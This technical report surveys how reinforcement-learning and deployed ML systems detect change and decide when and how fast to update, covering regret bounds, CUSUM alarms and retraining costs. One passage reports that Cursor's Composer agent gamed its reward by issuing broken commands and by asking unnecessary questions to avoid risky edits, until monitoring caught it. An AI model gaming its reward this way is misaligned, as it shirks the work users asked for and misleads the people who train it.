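Besbes and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, and that a learner that restarts at regular intervals nearly achieves this. When the world doesn't change, good learners achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

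A rough calculation explains the exponents. Suppose the learner forgets everything every $\ell$ steps. Finding the best option again costs a regret of order $\sqrt{\ell}$ in each period, or $T/\sqrt{\ell}$ over all $T/\ell$ periods. Outdated data costs at most about $V\ell$, because a change can mislead the learner only until the next restart. The total

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{\ell}} + V\ell$$

is smallest when $\ell$ is proportional to $(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

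Over a million steps, and leaving out constants, the learner should restart about every 2,150 steps if the budget $V$ is 10 and every 100 steps if it is 1,000. An operator who plans for 1,000 when the true budget is 10 restarts far too often and more than doubles the calculated regret. The opposite mistake is worse, because with restarts every 2,150 steps and a true budget of 1,000, the term for outdated data alone exceeds two million. That is more than all the reward available, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on regret.

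The rule therefore depends on a number that nobody has in advance. Records of past closures help only if the future resembles the past, and they may omit changes in options that nobody was using. Even the correct number gives little information about when changes will happen. Besbes and colleagues simulated two worlds with the same budget of 3. In one, the changes were spread over the whole run, and in the other, they all happened in the first third. The rule gives the same restart interval for both, although the second world stops changing after that.

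Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that periodic resets, a sliding window that drops old data, and gradual discounting can all achieve the optimal order of regret under a variation budget. But someone still has to choose the interval, the window or the discount. And if the budget grows in proportion to $T$, regret does too, so every learner keeps losing a fixed share of the possible reward.

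These intervals are also a poor guide to retraining large systems, because a bandit learner that restarts has only a few averages to relearn, whereas Google's robot arm would have had to relearn grasping from scratch.

### Attempts to do without the number

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presented a method called MASTER that was meant to work without a variation budget or a count of changes. It takes a learner designed for a fixed world, runs several copies of it over different lengths of time, and restarts everything when their results suggest that the world has changed.

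MASTER divides time into blocks whose lengths double. One copy of the learner runs for the whole block, and MASTER schedules shorter copies at random within it. A block of 1,024 steps, for example, has 16 slots of 64 steps, and with typical settings each slot has a one-in-four chance of getting its own copy. Where copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the actions and learns from them while the others pause. A new copy starts with no memory, so it tries options that the long-running copy has stopped trying. A robot could therefore discover that aisle A had reopened.

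Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts if a copy earns clearly more than the lowest of these estimates so far, which suggests that some option has improved. It also restarts if rewards fall clearly below the estimates on average, as they would after a closure. Wei and Luo derived a regret of order

$$\min\left\{ \sqrt{LT},\; V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T} \right\}$$

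where $L$ is one more than the number of changes. For 20 abrupt closures and reopenings in a million trips, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 4,600, compared with about 21,500 for $V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which turn out to be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out how large a discrepancy MASTER needs before it restarts. For the test that looks for improvements, the threshold is at least

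$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

At $T = 100{,}000$ this threshold is about 35, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no discrepancy can exceed 1. The other test's threshold is a third as high, which is also out of reach. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that detection needs at least 1.24 billion steps under the most favourable assumptions for both tests, and 143 billion with Wei and Luo's settings for a bandit with two options. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each making 20 trips an hour around the clock, would take about 7 years to make 1.24 billion trips and about 800 years to make 143 billion.

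Simulations confirmed this. In bandits with five options and 100,000 steps, MASTER detected no changes in any setting and performed much like a learner that restarted at random. Learners with a dedicated change detector did better. One of these learners raised about eight alarms per run on average when there were ten fairly large, evenly spaced changes, but only about one when the changes were small.

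Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report a more basic problem with MASTER, an error in the proof of its regret bound. The proof treats the random scheduling of copies as independent coin tosses, even after assuming that the current block is still running. But the copies affect when a test ends the block, so knowing that the block is still running changes the probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair the proof. MASTER's guarantee is therefore in doubt even for very long runs.

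Gerogiannis and colleagues' replacement, DARLING, tests for changes separately from learning. At regular intervals the agent acts at random for an episode, and DARLING uses the results only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed. If it detects a change, it restarts the learner. For MDPs with a limited number of states and actions, they proved that DARLING's regret is of the best achievable order, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the number of changes isn't known in advance.

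The proof requires changes to be far enough apart for DARLING to detect them and random actions to reach every state often enough. The schedule for the random episodes also depends on the total number of episodes. In tests on ten simulated environments, DARLING earned more reward than every rival method, even though most of the tests violated the first two assumptions. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines a change detector, forced exploration and an ordinary learner in much the same way, and improves results in nine kinds of bandit problem.

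These results are encouraging for systems that can experiment without much harm. A few random trips are probably acceptable in a warehouse, but a driverless car can't enter freeway lanes at random to find out which ones have closed.

### Computing an update after a small change

Regret measures the reward lost by not knowing what has changed. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) proved in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that an update can also take a lot of computation when the agent knows exactly what has changed. They start from a solved MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Each change affects one action in one state, moving some probability from one possible next state to another. The task is only to keep an approximate value for the starting state up to date through a long series of these changes.

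In the worst case, each update takes an average of nearly $S \times A \times H$ operations, the number of combinations of state, action and step in the problem. It takes that long even to tell whether the best policy's value ever reaches $H/4$ or always stays at or below $H/100$. The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that certain logic puzzles cannot be solved much faster than by trying every combination.

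Adding a new action is much easier. The time needed depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. Opening a new aisle resembles this case, while blocking an existing aisle resembles the hard case.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating. This is reasonable advice for the worst case, but many real changes are far easier to adapt to, such as a closed aisle on a planner's map or a displaced gripper on Google's robot arm. Their theorem rules out a method that needs little computation after every small change, so developers have to find out whether updating needs little computation on their own system.

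### The Bayesian answer

In principle, a Bayesian agent has a rule for when and how fast to adapt. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every way the world might change. It treats the hidden condition of the world, such as whether aisle A is open, as part of the state. The rules for how conditions change become fixed transition probabilities. The result is a partially observable MDP, a model in which the agent can't observe the whole state.

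Such a model has a best policy. An agent that follows it updates its beliefs after every trip by the laws of probability, so the prior and the data determine how fast it learns. It checks an option it is unsure about whenever the expected benefit to this trip and later ones exceeds the expected loss from checking.

A simplified version of the aisle problem gives an idea of the result. Suppose a blocked aisle has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reopening before each trip, and then stays open for a long time. The robot uses B but checks A every $n$ trips. A failed check costs 30 seconds, and a reopening goes unnoticed for about $n/2$ trips at 20 seconds each. The expected cost of one closure, in seconds, is roughly

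$$\frac{30 \times 1{,}000}{n} + 10n$$

which is smallest at $n \approx 55$. Checking every 55 trips costs about 18 minutes per closure.

How often the robot should check a closed aisle depends heavily on the assumed chance of reopening. If closures really last 100,000 trips on average, it should check about every 550 trips, and checking every 55 makes the total loss five times as large as necessary. The robot could start with a prior over the chance of reopening and update it from experience, but that would take many closures, and it would have to assume that the chance doesn't change. If the prior also gives zero probability to two aisles closing together, the robot will never infer that they have, whatever it observes.

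A full plan also takes a lot of computation, because it has to allow for every combination of open and closed aisles. Thirty aisles have more than a billion combinations. Gazi and colleagues point out that an agent can always treat its entire history as the state, but that this state may be far too large in practice. With two aisles and two possible outcomes per trip, there are more than a trillion possible histories after 20 trips. The problem is still hard when the agent knows how the world changes. A bandit whose options keep changing by a known random process is called a *restless bandit*. Besbes and colleagues describe such bandits as notoriously hard, which is why researchers mostly rely on approximations.

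### When learning should never stop

Abel and colleagues, whose experiment compared the two step sizes, informally define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning".

The formal definition starts with a *basis* $\Lambda_B$, a set of fixed behaviours such as all the policies that a particular neural network can represent. A learning rule selects one of these behaviours after each new experience. An agent *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like one fixed member of the basis forever. Let $\Lambda$ be the set of available agents and $\Lambda^*$ the subset that performs best in the environment. The problem is continual relative to $\Lambda_B$ if no agent in $\Lambda^*$ reaches the basis.

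For the warehouse robot, the basis might contain two behaviours, "always use A" and "always use B". If A keeps closing and reopening, the best robot keeps switching between them, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "use A until it is blocked, then use B and check A every 55 trips", and that behaviour is optimal, the best robot can adopt it permanently, and the same problem is no longer continual.

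Abel and colleagues accept this dependence. They argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because the available memory and computing power limit which behaviours a developer can build. Some problems clearly fall outside the definition. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game and so has nothing to gain from further learning.

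The definition helps identify where freezing a policy is a mistake, but it doesn't specify a step size or a schedule for checking old options. Abel and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever settle on one behaviour.

Reinforcement learning lacks a principled rule for adapting in the sense that no known practical rule can determine when and how fast every agent should adapt without information or assumptions about how its world changes. The aisles illustrate why better mathematics alone can't fill this gap. Suppose aisle A is blocked in two warehouses, and it reopens after a day in one but never in the other. Until the robot checks A, its experience in both is identical, so any rule must make it check equally soon in both. Checking early wastes time in the warehouse where A stays blocked, and checking late wastes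 time in the one where it reopens.

Agents can still adapt, and not every choice of step size is a guess. A robot with a constant step size left the blocked aisle after five trips, and DARLING can detect changes without being given the number of changes in advance, provided it is acceptable for the agent to act at random. If maintenance records show how long closures usually last, an operator can calculate a reasonable interval between checks.

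## Deciding when to update

A robot that checks a closed aisle too early loses half a minute. Updating a whole fleet or retraining a language model takes far more time and money, so the operator has to decide whether anything has changed and then whether an update is worthwhile now. A statistical test can establish that a failure rate has risen, but the right response also depends on how serious the extra failures are and how expensive an update would be.

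### What to watch

The most direct signal is the reward, or some other measure of success such as deliveries per hour or the share of grasps that hold. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, gives the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm when the model's score on recent cases falls more than a set margin below its validation score. The operator needs the right answers to compute this score, and they often come late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until after an investigation or a complaint, or that a borrower has defaulted until months after making the loan. If answers take 60 days to arrive, any alarm based on them comes at least 60 days after the change. Some answers never arrive. For example, a bank can't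 observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Operators therefore also watch signals that are available at once.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or success rate | Changes that make results worse | New opportunities that the system never tries |
| Errors, checked against correct answers | Which kinds of case go wrong | Cases whose answers are late or never arrive |
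| Inputs | New packaging, lighting or customers | A new answer to an old question |
| Outputs and confidence | A jump in one answer, or in uncertainty | Confident mistakes in the usual proportions |
| Prediction error | An action that no longer has its usual result | Changes in places the system doesn't go |

Inputs are the easiest signal to collect, but they are a poor guide to performance. A monitor that tracks only the questions people ask a chatbot can't detect that an election has changed one of the answers. Inputs can also change without hurting the model, and according to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), methods that look for shifts in unlabelled data tend to raise false alarms when this happens. An alternative is to track how often several models that agreed on the training data disagree on new inputs. When they disagree, the training data probably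 doesn't determine the right answers.

An operator who detects a harmful shift in the inputs still has to find its cause before deciding what to repair. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Suppose the records suddenly contain many customers with no listening activity. Perhaps people are listening less, in which case more of them will cancel and the model may need retraining. Or the data pipeline may have failed to match customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The operator should then repair the pipeline instead of retraining, because a new model would learn from the false zeros.

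Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lower when the model misses cancellations or predicts ones that don't happen. They used two established methods that need no new answers. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones. Its average error was 0.01 when behaviour had changed but 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. Optimal transport pairs current records with old ones and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same. Its error was 0.05 for the pipeline failure but 0.41 for the change in behaviour. When both happened together, the error was 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport. Assuming that the score hadn't changed gave a smaller error of 0.06.

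Their own method uses records of pipeline faults, such as failed matches, to reproduce those faults in old data with known outcomes. It accounts for changes in the customers separately. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, the method generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much each repair would help. It works only for faults that the pipeline records, so an operator has to set up the recording before a fault occurs.

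For a system that acts, prediction error is often the fastest sign that its policy is out of date. The operator compares the predicted result of each action with the actual result, as Amazon could with its traffic forecasts. But this reveals a change only after the system takes an action that the change affects. In one test in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a yellow key opens a door at first and later only a blue key does, with nothing in the scene to indicate the change. An agent can detect it as soon as the yellow key fails. In another test, deadly lava becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shortcut. DreamerV2, an established learning method, never found the shortcut. Along the old route, its predictions stayed accurate and its reward stayed the same.

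### How long a reliable alarm takes

Any of these signals varies by chance, so an operator needs a rule for telling a real change from a run of bad luck. A standard one is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. The operator specifies the probability of each outcome under normal conditions, $f_0$, and after the change to be detected, $f_1$. The test keeps a score that starts at zero, and after each outcome $X_n$ it updates the score to

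$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right\}$$

Each outcome raises the score if it is more likely after the change than under normal conditions, and lowers it if it is less likely. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't push it far down and delay a later alarm. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose a robot arm normally fails in 2% of its attempts, and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 5%. Each failure adds $\ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.916$ to the score, and each success subtracts 0.031. At a failure rate of 2%, the score drifts downwards and stays near zero. At 5%, it rises by an average of 0.0163 per attempt:

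$$0.05 \times 0.916 - 0.95 \times 0.031 \approx 0.0163$$

This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two conditions, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives a simple guarantee: with threshold $h$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ observations. A threshold of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$ therefore produces at most about one false alarm per 10,000 attempts. The *detection delay*, the time between the change and the alarm, is on average about

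$$\frac{9.21}{0.0163} \approx 570 \text{ attempts}$$

At a hundred attempts an hour, this takes nearly six hours, and in that time the arm fails about 28 times instead of the usual 11. If the failure rate jumps to 20% and the operator has set the test for that rate, each failure adds 2.30 and the delay is about 31 attempts, or 19 minutes.

A better test wouldn't shorten this delay much. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, when false alarms are rare, no test with the same false-alarm rate can have an average delay much below the threshold divided by the divergence. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) still gives the same limit. Accepting one false alarm per 1,000 attempts instead of one per 10,000 would only cut the delay for the rise to 5% from about 570 attempts to about 420.

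It is safer to set the test for the smallest change worth detecting. If the operator sets it for a rate of 5% and the rate jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 58 attempts instead of 31, which is usually tolerable. If the operator sets it for 20% and the rate rises only to 5%, the score keeps drifting downwards, and the test may not raise an alarm for a very long time.

CUSUM can work with thousands of observations, while MASTER needed billions, partly because the operator supplies both failure rates in advance. This simple form of CUSUM also assumes that attempts are independent. If a delivery of damaged boxes causes ten failures in a row, the test may raise an alarm even though nothing lasting has changed.

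A fleet's operator can run one test on the pooled results of all the robots or a separate test for each. If every robot has the same fault, pooling detects it much faster, since 1,000 arms together make 570 attempts before each has tried once. Separate tests are better for finding a single worn gripper, but they produce more false alarms. With 1,000 tests at the threshold above, the fleet could have a false alarm every ten rounds, where each arm makes one attempt per round. Reducing that to one every 10,000 rounds requires a threshold of $\ln 10{,}000{,}000$, which raises the delay for each arm to about 990 attempts.

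### Rare and dangerous events

Detecting a shift takes a certain number of observations, so the delay depends on how often they arrive. Xie and colleagues give the example of a small shift that took 60 samples to detect, which is one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second and two months for a daily measurement. Even a large fleet collects evidence about dangerous events slowly.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has one dangerous event per 100,000 trips, and the rate doubles. With the same threshold, CUSUM takes about 2.4 million trips to detect the change, during which the fleet has about 48 dangerous events. If the events were rarer, detection would take more trips but nearly the same number of events. CUSUM detects a tenfold rise after about 7 events. The operator could lower the threshold, since the guarantee about false alarms is very cautious when almost every trip is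 uneventful. But even with half the threshold, the fleet would have about 24 dangerous events before CUSUM detected the doubling.

No operator should wait for that many. Operators can instead count more frequent events that precede the dangerous ones, such as hard braking near cones or mismatches between a car's cameras and its map. If these events are a thousand times as common and rise in the same proportion, the test needs only a thousandth of the trips. They may not rise together, however, because a car that wrongly classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence may not brake at all.

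The other remedy is to investigate every dangerous event individually. If a log shows that the software classified a closure correctly and the car entered anyway, that proves there is a fault, even if nobody can tell whether this is happening more often.

For ordinary failures, a test may instead have so much data that it detects changes too small to matter. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds a tolerance to its test, which raises an alarm only if there is evidence that the model's running average loss has exceeded the normal level by more than that amount. The test also limits the probability of a false alarm. Choosing a sensible tolerance requires knowing how much harm the losses cause.

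### When an update pays for itself

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) lists what an update involves besides computing: collecting and cleaning data, employing experts to deploy and maintain the model, and accepting the higher risk that comes with a new one. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, arrived with a software release.

The simplest case is a system that gets steadily worse. Suppose that just after an update it loses nothing, and that the daily loss then grows by $d$ each day. After $t$ days it is losing $dt$ a day, so over $n$ days the losses add up to about $dn^2/2$. If each update costs $C$ and the operator updates every $n$ days, the average daily cost is

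$$\frac{C}{n} + \frac{dn}{2}$$

Frequent updates make the first term large, and rare ones make the second term large. The sum is smallest when $C/n^2 = d/2$, which gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}$$

If an update costs \$5,000 and the daily loss grows by \$100 each day, the best interval between updates is 10 days. The operator then pays an average of \$500 a day for updates and loses an average of \$500 a day to staleness, a total of \$1,000 a day.

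An operator rarely knows $d$ precisely. If it is really \$400, updating every 10 days costs \$500 + \$2,000 = \$2,500 a day. The best interval, 5 days, would cost \$2,000 a day, so a fourfold error in $d$ raises the cost by 25%. The increase is also 25% if $d$ is only \$25, because the 10-day schedule then costs \$625 a day, compared with \$500 for the best interval of 20 days. A rough estimate of $d$ is therefore good enough for setting a schedule, as long as the decline is steady.

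Because of the square root, cutting the price of an update by a factor of 100, from \$5,000 to \$50, shortens the best interval only by a factor of 10, from 10 days to 1. The square root also applies when something slows the decline. If web search removes three quarters of the loss from a language model's outdated facts, its developer can wait twice as long before retraining.

When changes are sudden, updating after an alarm can cost much less than updating on a fixed schedule. Suppose a supplier changes its packaging about once every 100 days, each change costs \$1,000 a day until the operator updates the picking arm, and each update costs \$5,000. The best fixed schedule is an update about every 32 days, which costs about \$316 a day, and most of those updates happen when nothing has changed since the last one. An operator who updates only after an alarm, and takes two days to respond,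 pays about \$70 a day, of which \$50 is for updates and \$20 is for losses during the two-day delay. One false alarm per 100 days, with an unnecessary update after each, would raise the total to \$120 a day.

Whether to update on a schedule or when an alarm goes off therefore depends on how the system goes out of date. A schedule suits a language model whose forecasting gets worse by a quarter of a percentage point a month, while a picking arm that works well until the boxes change needs an alarm. Neither is necessary when a warehouse operator moves the shelves, because the operator knows the date in advance and can have the new map ready that morning.

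### Schedules, triggers and forecasts

In a synthetic test described in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a system that retrained when its error rose was more accurate than one that retrained the same number of times at fixed intervals. But a trigger based on error alone ignores the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a method that weighs this cost against the cost of keeping a stale model. One version retrains when the estimated cost of staleness passes a threshold, and another uses past data to find the best fixed interval.

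Regol and colleagues went further and forecast how well future models would do. They divide time into periods and measure the cost of one retraining by

$$\alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

where $c$ is the price of retraining, $e$ the cost of one mistake and $N$ the number of predictions per period. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, retraining costs as much as getting a tenth of one period's predictions wrong. The total to minimise is $\alpha$ times the number of retrainings, plus the sum of the error rates in all periods.

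The UPF method fits a simple regression to the record of past models to predict the error rate of a model trained in one period and used in another. The prediction depends mainly on when each period falls, the gap between them and how much the data has shifted. UPF also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total future cost of each option, retraining now or keeping the current model. The real cost should exceed this estimate only 5% of the time. UPF retrains if the estimate for retraining is lower.

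Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real datasets and two synthetic ones. They give results for high and low retraining costs ($\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$) on a dataset of electricity prices, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. ADWIN, a standard detector, triggers retraining when the distribution of the answers changes. The last row gives the best possible schedule, computed with full knowledge of the future.

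| Method | Retrainings, expensive | Total cost, expensive | Retrainings, cheap | Total cost, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, strict threshold | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN doesn't factor in the cost of retraining, so it retrained equally often whether that cost was high or low. When the cost was high, the best decision was never to retrain, even though the data was changing, and UPF nearly matched the best possible schedule. When the cost was low, UPF retrained less than half as often as it should have and its total cost was 16% above the minimum, but the other methods did worse.

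Regol and colleagues averaged each method's cost over a range of prices. UPF had the lowest average cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly ahead on the seventh, flight delays. But UPF's lead over the next best method was less than half a percent on three of the six. Its lead was largest on photographs from wildlife cameras, where its cost was 18% lower.

The same results are a reason to be cautious about simple performance triggers. At the stricter of its two settings, FHDDM, a detector that monitors the model's own performance, did better than CARA's fixed interval on both synthetic datasets but worse on all five real ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CARA's interval takes the cost of retraining into account and FHDDM can't. But many companies set their alarms the same way, by choosing a significance level without considering cost.

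A learned trigger also needs a history to learn from. In the main experiments, UPF started with the models and data from about seven earlier periods, and it needs correct answers from each new period. An operator about to make a first update has no such history, so the square-root rule with a rough estimate of $d$ is probably the best starting point.

Frequent updates can do harm even when they use no resources. In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that forecasts how valuable each action will be at the end of an interval and adjusts its policy towards that forecast. Suppose a recommendation system expects a user's taste to change this month but doesn't know when. If it switches fully to the new recommendations at once, it does badly until the taste changes. It can do better by moving partway and then holding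 the policy for a while.

Lee and colleagues proved that when the environment changes, pausing updates for some length of time reduces the upper bound on regret, compared with updating constantly, and that when the environment doesn't change, the best pause is zero. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee lower regret, but in simulations of a swimming robot and a running one, constant updating didn't always earn the most reward. These results are for agents that act on a forecast, so they don't show that an agent should wait after a change it has already observed.

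### Whether learning should stop at all

Every method so far assumes a frozen policy that somebody replaces from time to time. Behdin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong design for many systems. Their argument applies to what they call *measurable deployment*, in which a system can't find the best policy but still receives a reward signal that measures its performance. Under train-then-fix, such a system loses reward between retrainings. A system that kept learning from the signal could avoid most of these losses, and it could find a good time to change without waiting for anyone to notice a problem.

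Their main commercial examples are Cursor and Lyft. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. A simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

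$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of continued learning. For every 100 suggestions the old model made, the new one makes 79, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number accepted rises by only about 1%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making fewer suggestions, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. A model trained once with the same reward and then frozen might have done as well, and the comparison with "the previous model" can't rule that out because Cursor trained the two models differently. The rapid releases aren't evidence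 of a fast-changing world either. As Behdin and colleagues acknowledge, Cursor's training method needs fresh data from the latest version of the model, and would need it even if programmers' habits never changed.

Lyft's example is closer to continuous learning. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds it matches riders with drivers to raise these expected earnings, then uses the results to correct its estimates. Lyft tested it by switching whole regions back and forth between the old and new algorithms, because if it had given the new one to only half of the users, both halves would have shared the same drivers. With the new algorithm, 13% fewer requests went without an available driver and riders cancelled 3% less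 often. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than \$30 million a year.

The old algorithm matched drivers without considering where each trip would leave them. The new one planned ahead and also learned during use, so the experiment measured the combined effect of both changes. To separate them, Lyft would have had to test a third version with the same forward-looking estimates, frozen at last week's values. In Kellogg Insight (2023), Martin, one of the researchers, attributes the gain to better use of the drivers, which either change could have produced.

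Azagirre and colleagues give evidence that the estimates tracked real changes. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed well above those of the week before and later came back down. A table frozen a week earlier would have missed this. But much of the variation in a driver's value followed the hour of the day and the day of the week, which a frozen table could also capture. The published results don't show how much of the \$30 million came from weeks like that one in Miami.

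Behdin and colleagues provide only one matched comparison, a toy simulation in which an agent learns to swing a pendulum upright while rust gradually stiffens the joint. They saved copies of the agent's policy every 30,000 steps and ran them without further learning. With no rust, the copies came to do as well as the agent that kept learning. When the joint rusted, the copies got worse while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance, and this pattern appeared across 30 runs. The result shows that freezing a policy can hurt performance when the environment changes steadily and every step brings a reliable reward. It doesn't show whether saving a copy every 3,000 steps would have removed most of the difference.

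### The case for freezing

Developers can test a frozen policy before they release it, and the results still apply a month later if conditions haven't changed. If the policy keeps learning, it soon differs from the version they tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing a policy is also risky, because it gets worse as the world changes, and that operators can monitor a learning system and keep a fallback policy ready. Which risk is larger depends on how fast the world changes and how much damage a bad update can do before somebody stops it.

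A system can learn the wrong thing from its users. Cursor later applied similar training to Composer, its coding agent, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the agent was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. An unnecessary question wastes a programmer's time, but a car that learned to exploit a similar gap in its reward could injure someone before anybody noticed.

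Composer's results are also better evidence than Tab's for learning from live use. In tests on users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by about 2%, dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%, and the agent responded 10% faster. But more training can improve a model even when the world isn't changing, so these gains don't measure how much an older version would have lost by going stale.

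A second objection is that many systems don't get a usable reward after deployment. Behdin and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to systems with a signal that operators can trust. The three cases in this report differ greatly in how reliable their signals are. A picking arm can detect within seconds whether it is holding something. A chatbot's users can rate an answer, but someone who asks about lead in the blood usually can't tell that the advice relies on outdated thresholds, and may well rate it highly. A driverless car that passes through a closed lane without hitting anything completes its trip on time, so a reward based on trips and collisions would be high despite the mistake. Continual learning from such signals could make the chatbot more pleasing and the car more confident without making either more accurate.

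The third objection is that scheduled retraining already adapts the policy. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system that, like Lyft's, estimates the value of drivers' positions, but relies on periodic retraining. Gazi and colleagues describe practical reinforcement learning as a repeated cycle in which an agent may learn during a deployment, and people analyse the data between deployments and then release a revised system. This cycle is useful when the change is more than a shift in numbers. For example, if a hospital starts to use a new kind of sensor, somebody has to redesign what the agent observes, because its learning rule can't.

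Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn. They object that people usually decide when it happens, which limits the system to changes that people notice. The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest. Cursor's process is itself a fast version of train-then-fix. The company takes about five hours to produce a new version of Composer and tests each version for regressions before release. Users then work with fixed weights until the next version arrives.

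Under the square-root rule, the best interval between updates approaches zero as the cost of an update, $C$, does, so a schedule turns into continual learning. Cursor and Lyft are close to continual learning because feedback arrives quickly, a bad suggestion or match does little harm, and one more update costs almost nothing. For a driverless car, $C$ includes enough testing to rule out new dangers, and faster computers don't reduce that cost. Its developers can still update the map every few minutes, since wrongly marking a road as closed usually causes only a detour, but they change the driving policy much less often.

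## Deciding how fast to learn

Somebody has to choose the step size, which is how far each update moves the system, whether updates come every few seconds or every few months. As the closed aisle illustrated, a system with a large step size overreacts to one-off delays, while one with a small step size responds late to real changes. An exact formula gives the best compromise for one kind of change, a steady random drift.

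### A formula for steady drift

Suppose the true average time $z$ for a warehouse route changes slightly after every trip. Each change is random, with mean zero and variance $q$, so $z$ follows what mathematicians call a *random walk*. Each measured time $y$ differs from $z$ by random noise with variance $r$. The robot corrects its estimate $m$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of each error:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(y - m)$$

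Let $P$ be the variance of the estimate's error just before a trip. The correction shrinks it to $(1-\alpha)^2 P$ but brings in $\alpha^2 r$ from the noise, and the next drift adds $q$. In the long run these effects balance, so $P = (1-\alpha)^2 P + \alpha^2 r + q$, which rearranges to

$$P = \frac{\alpha\, r}{2-\alpha} + \frac{q}{\alpha\,(2-\alpha)}$$

The first term is the error from following noise, which grows with the step size. The second is the error from lagging behind the drift, which shrinks as the step size grows. Their sum is smallest when $\alpha^2 r = q(1-\alpha)$, so the best step size depends only on the ratio $\rho = q/r$:

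$$\alpha^* = \frac{-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + 4\rho}}{2}$$

Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give this formula for a noise variance of 1 and trace it to work by Richard Sutton in 1981.

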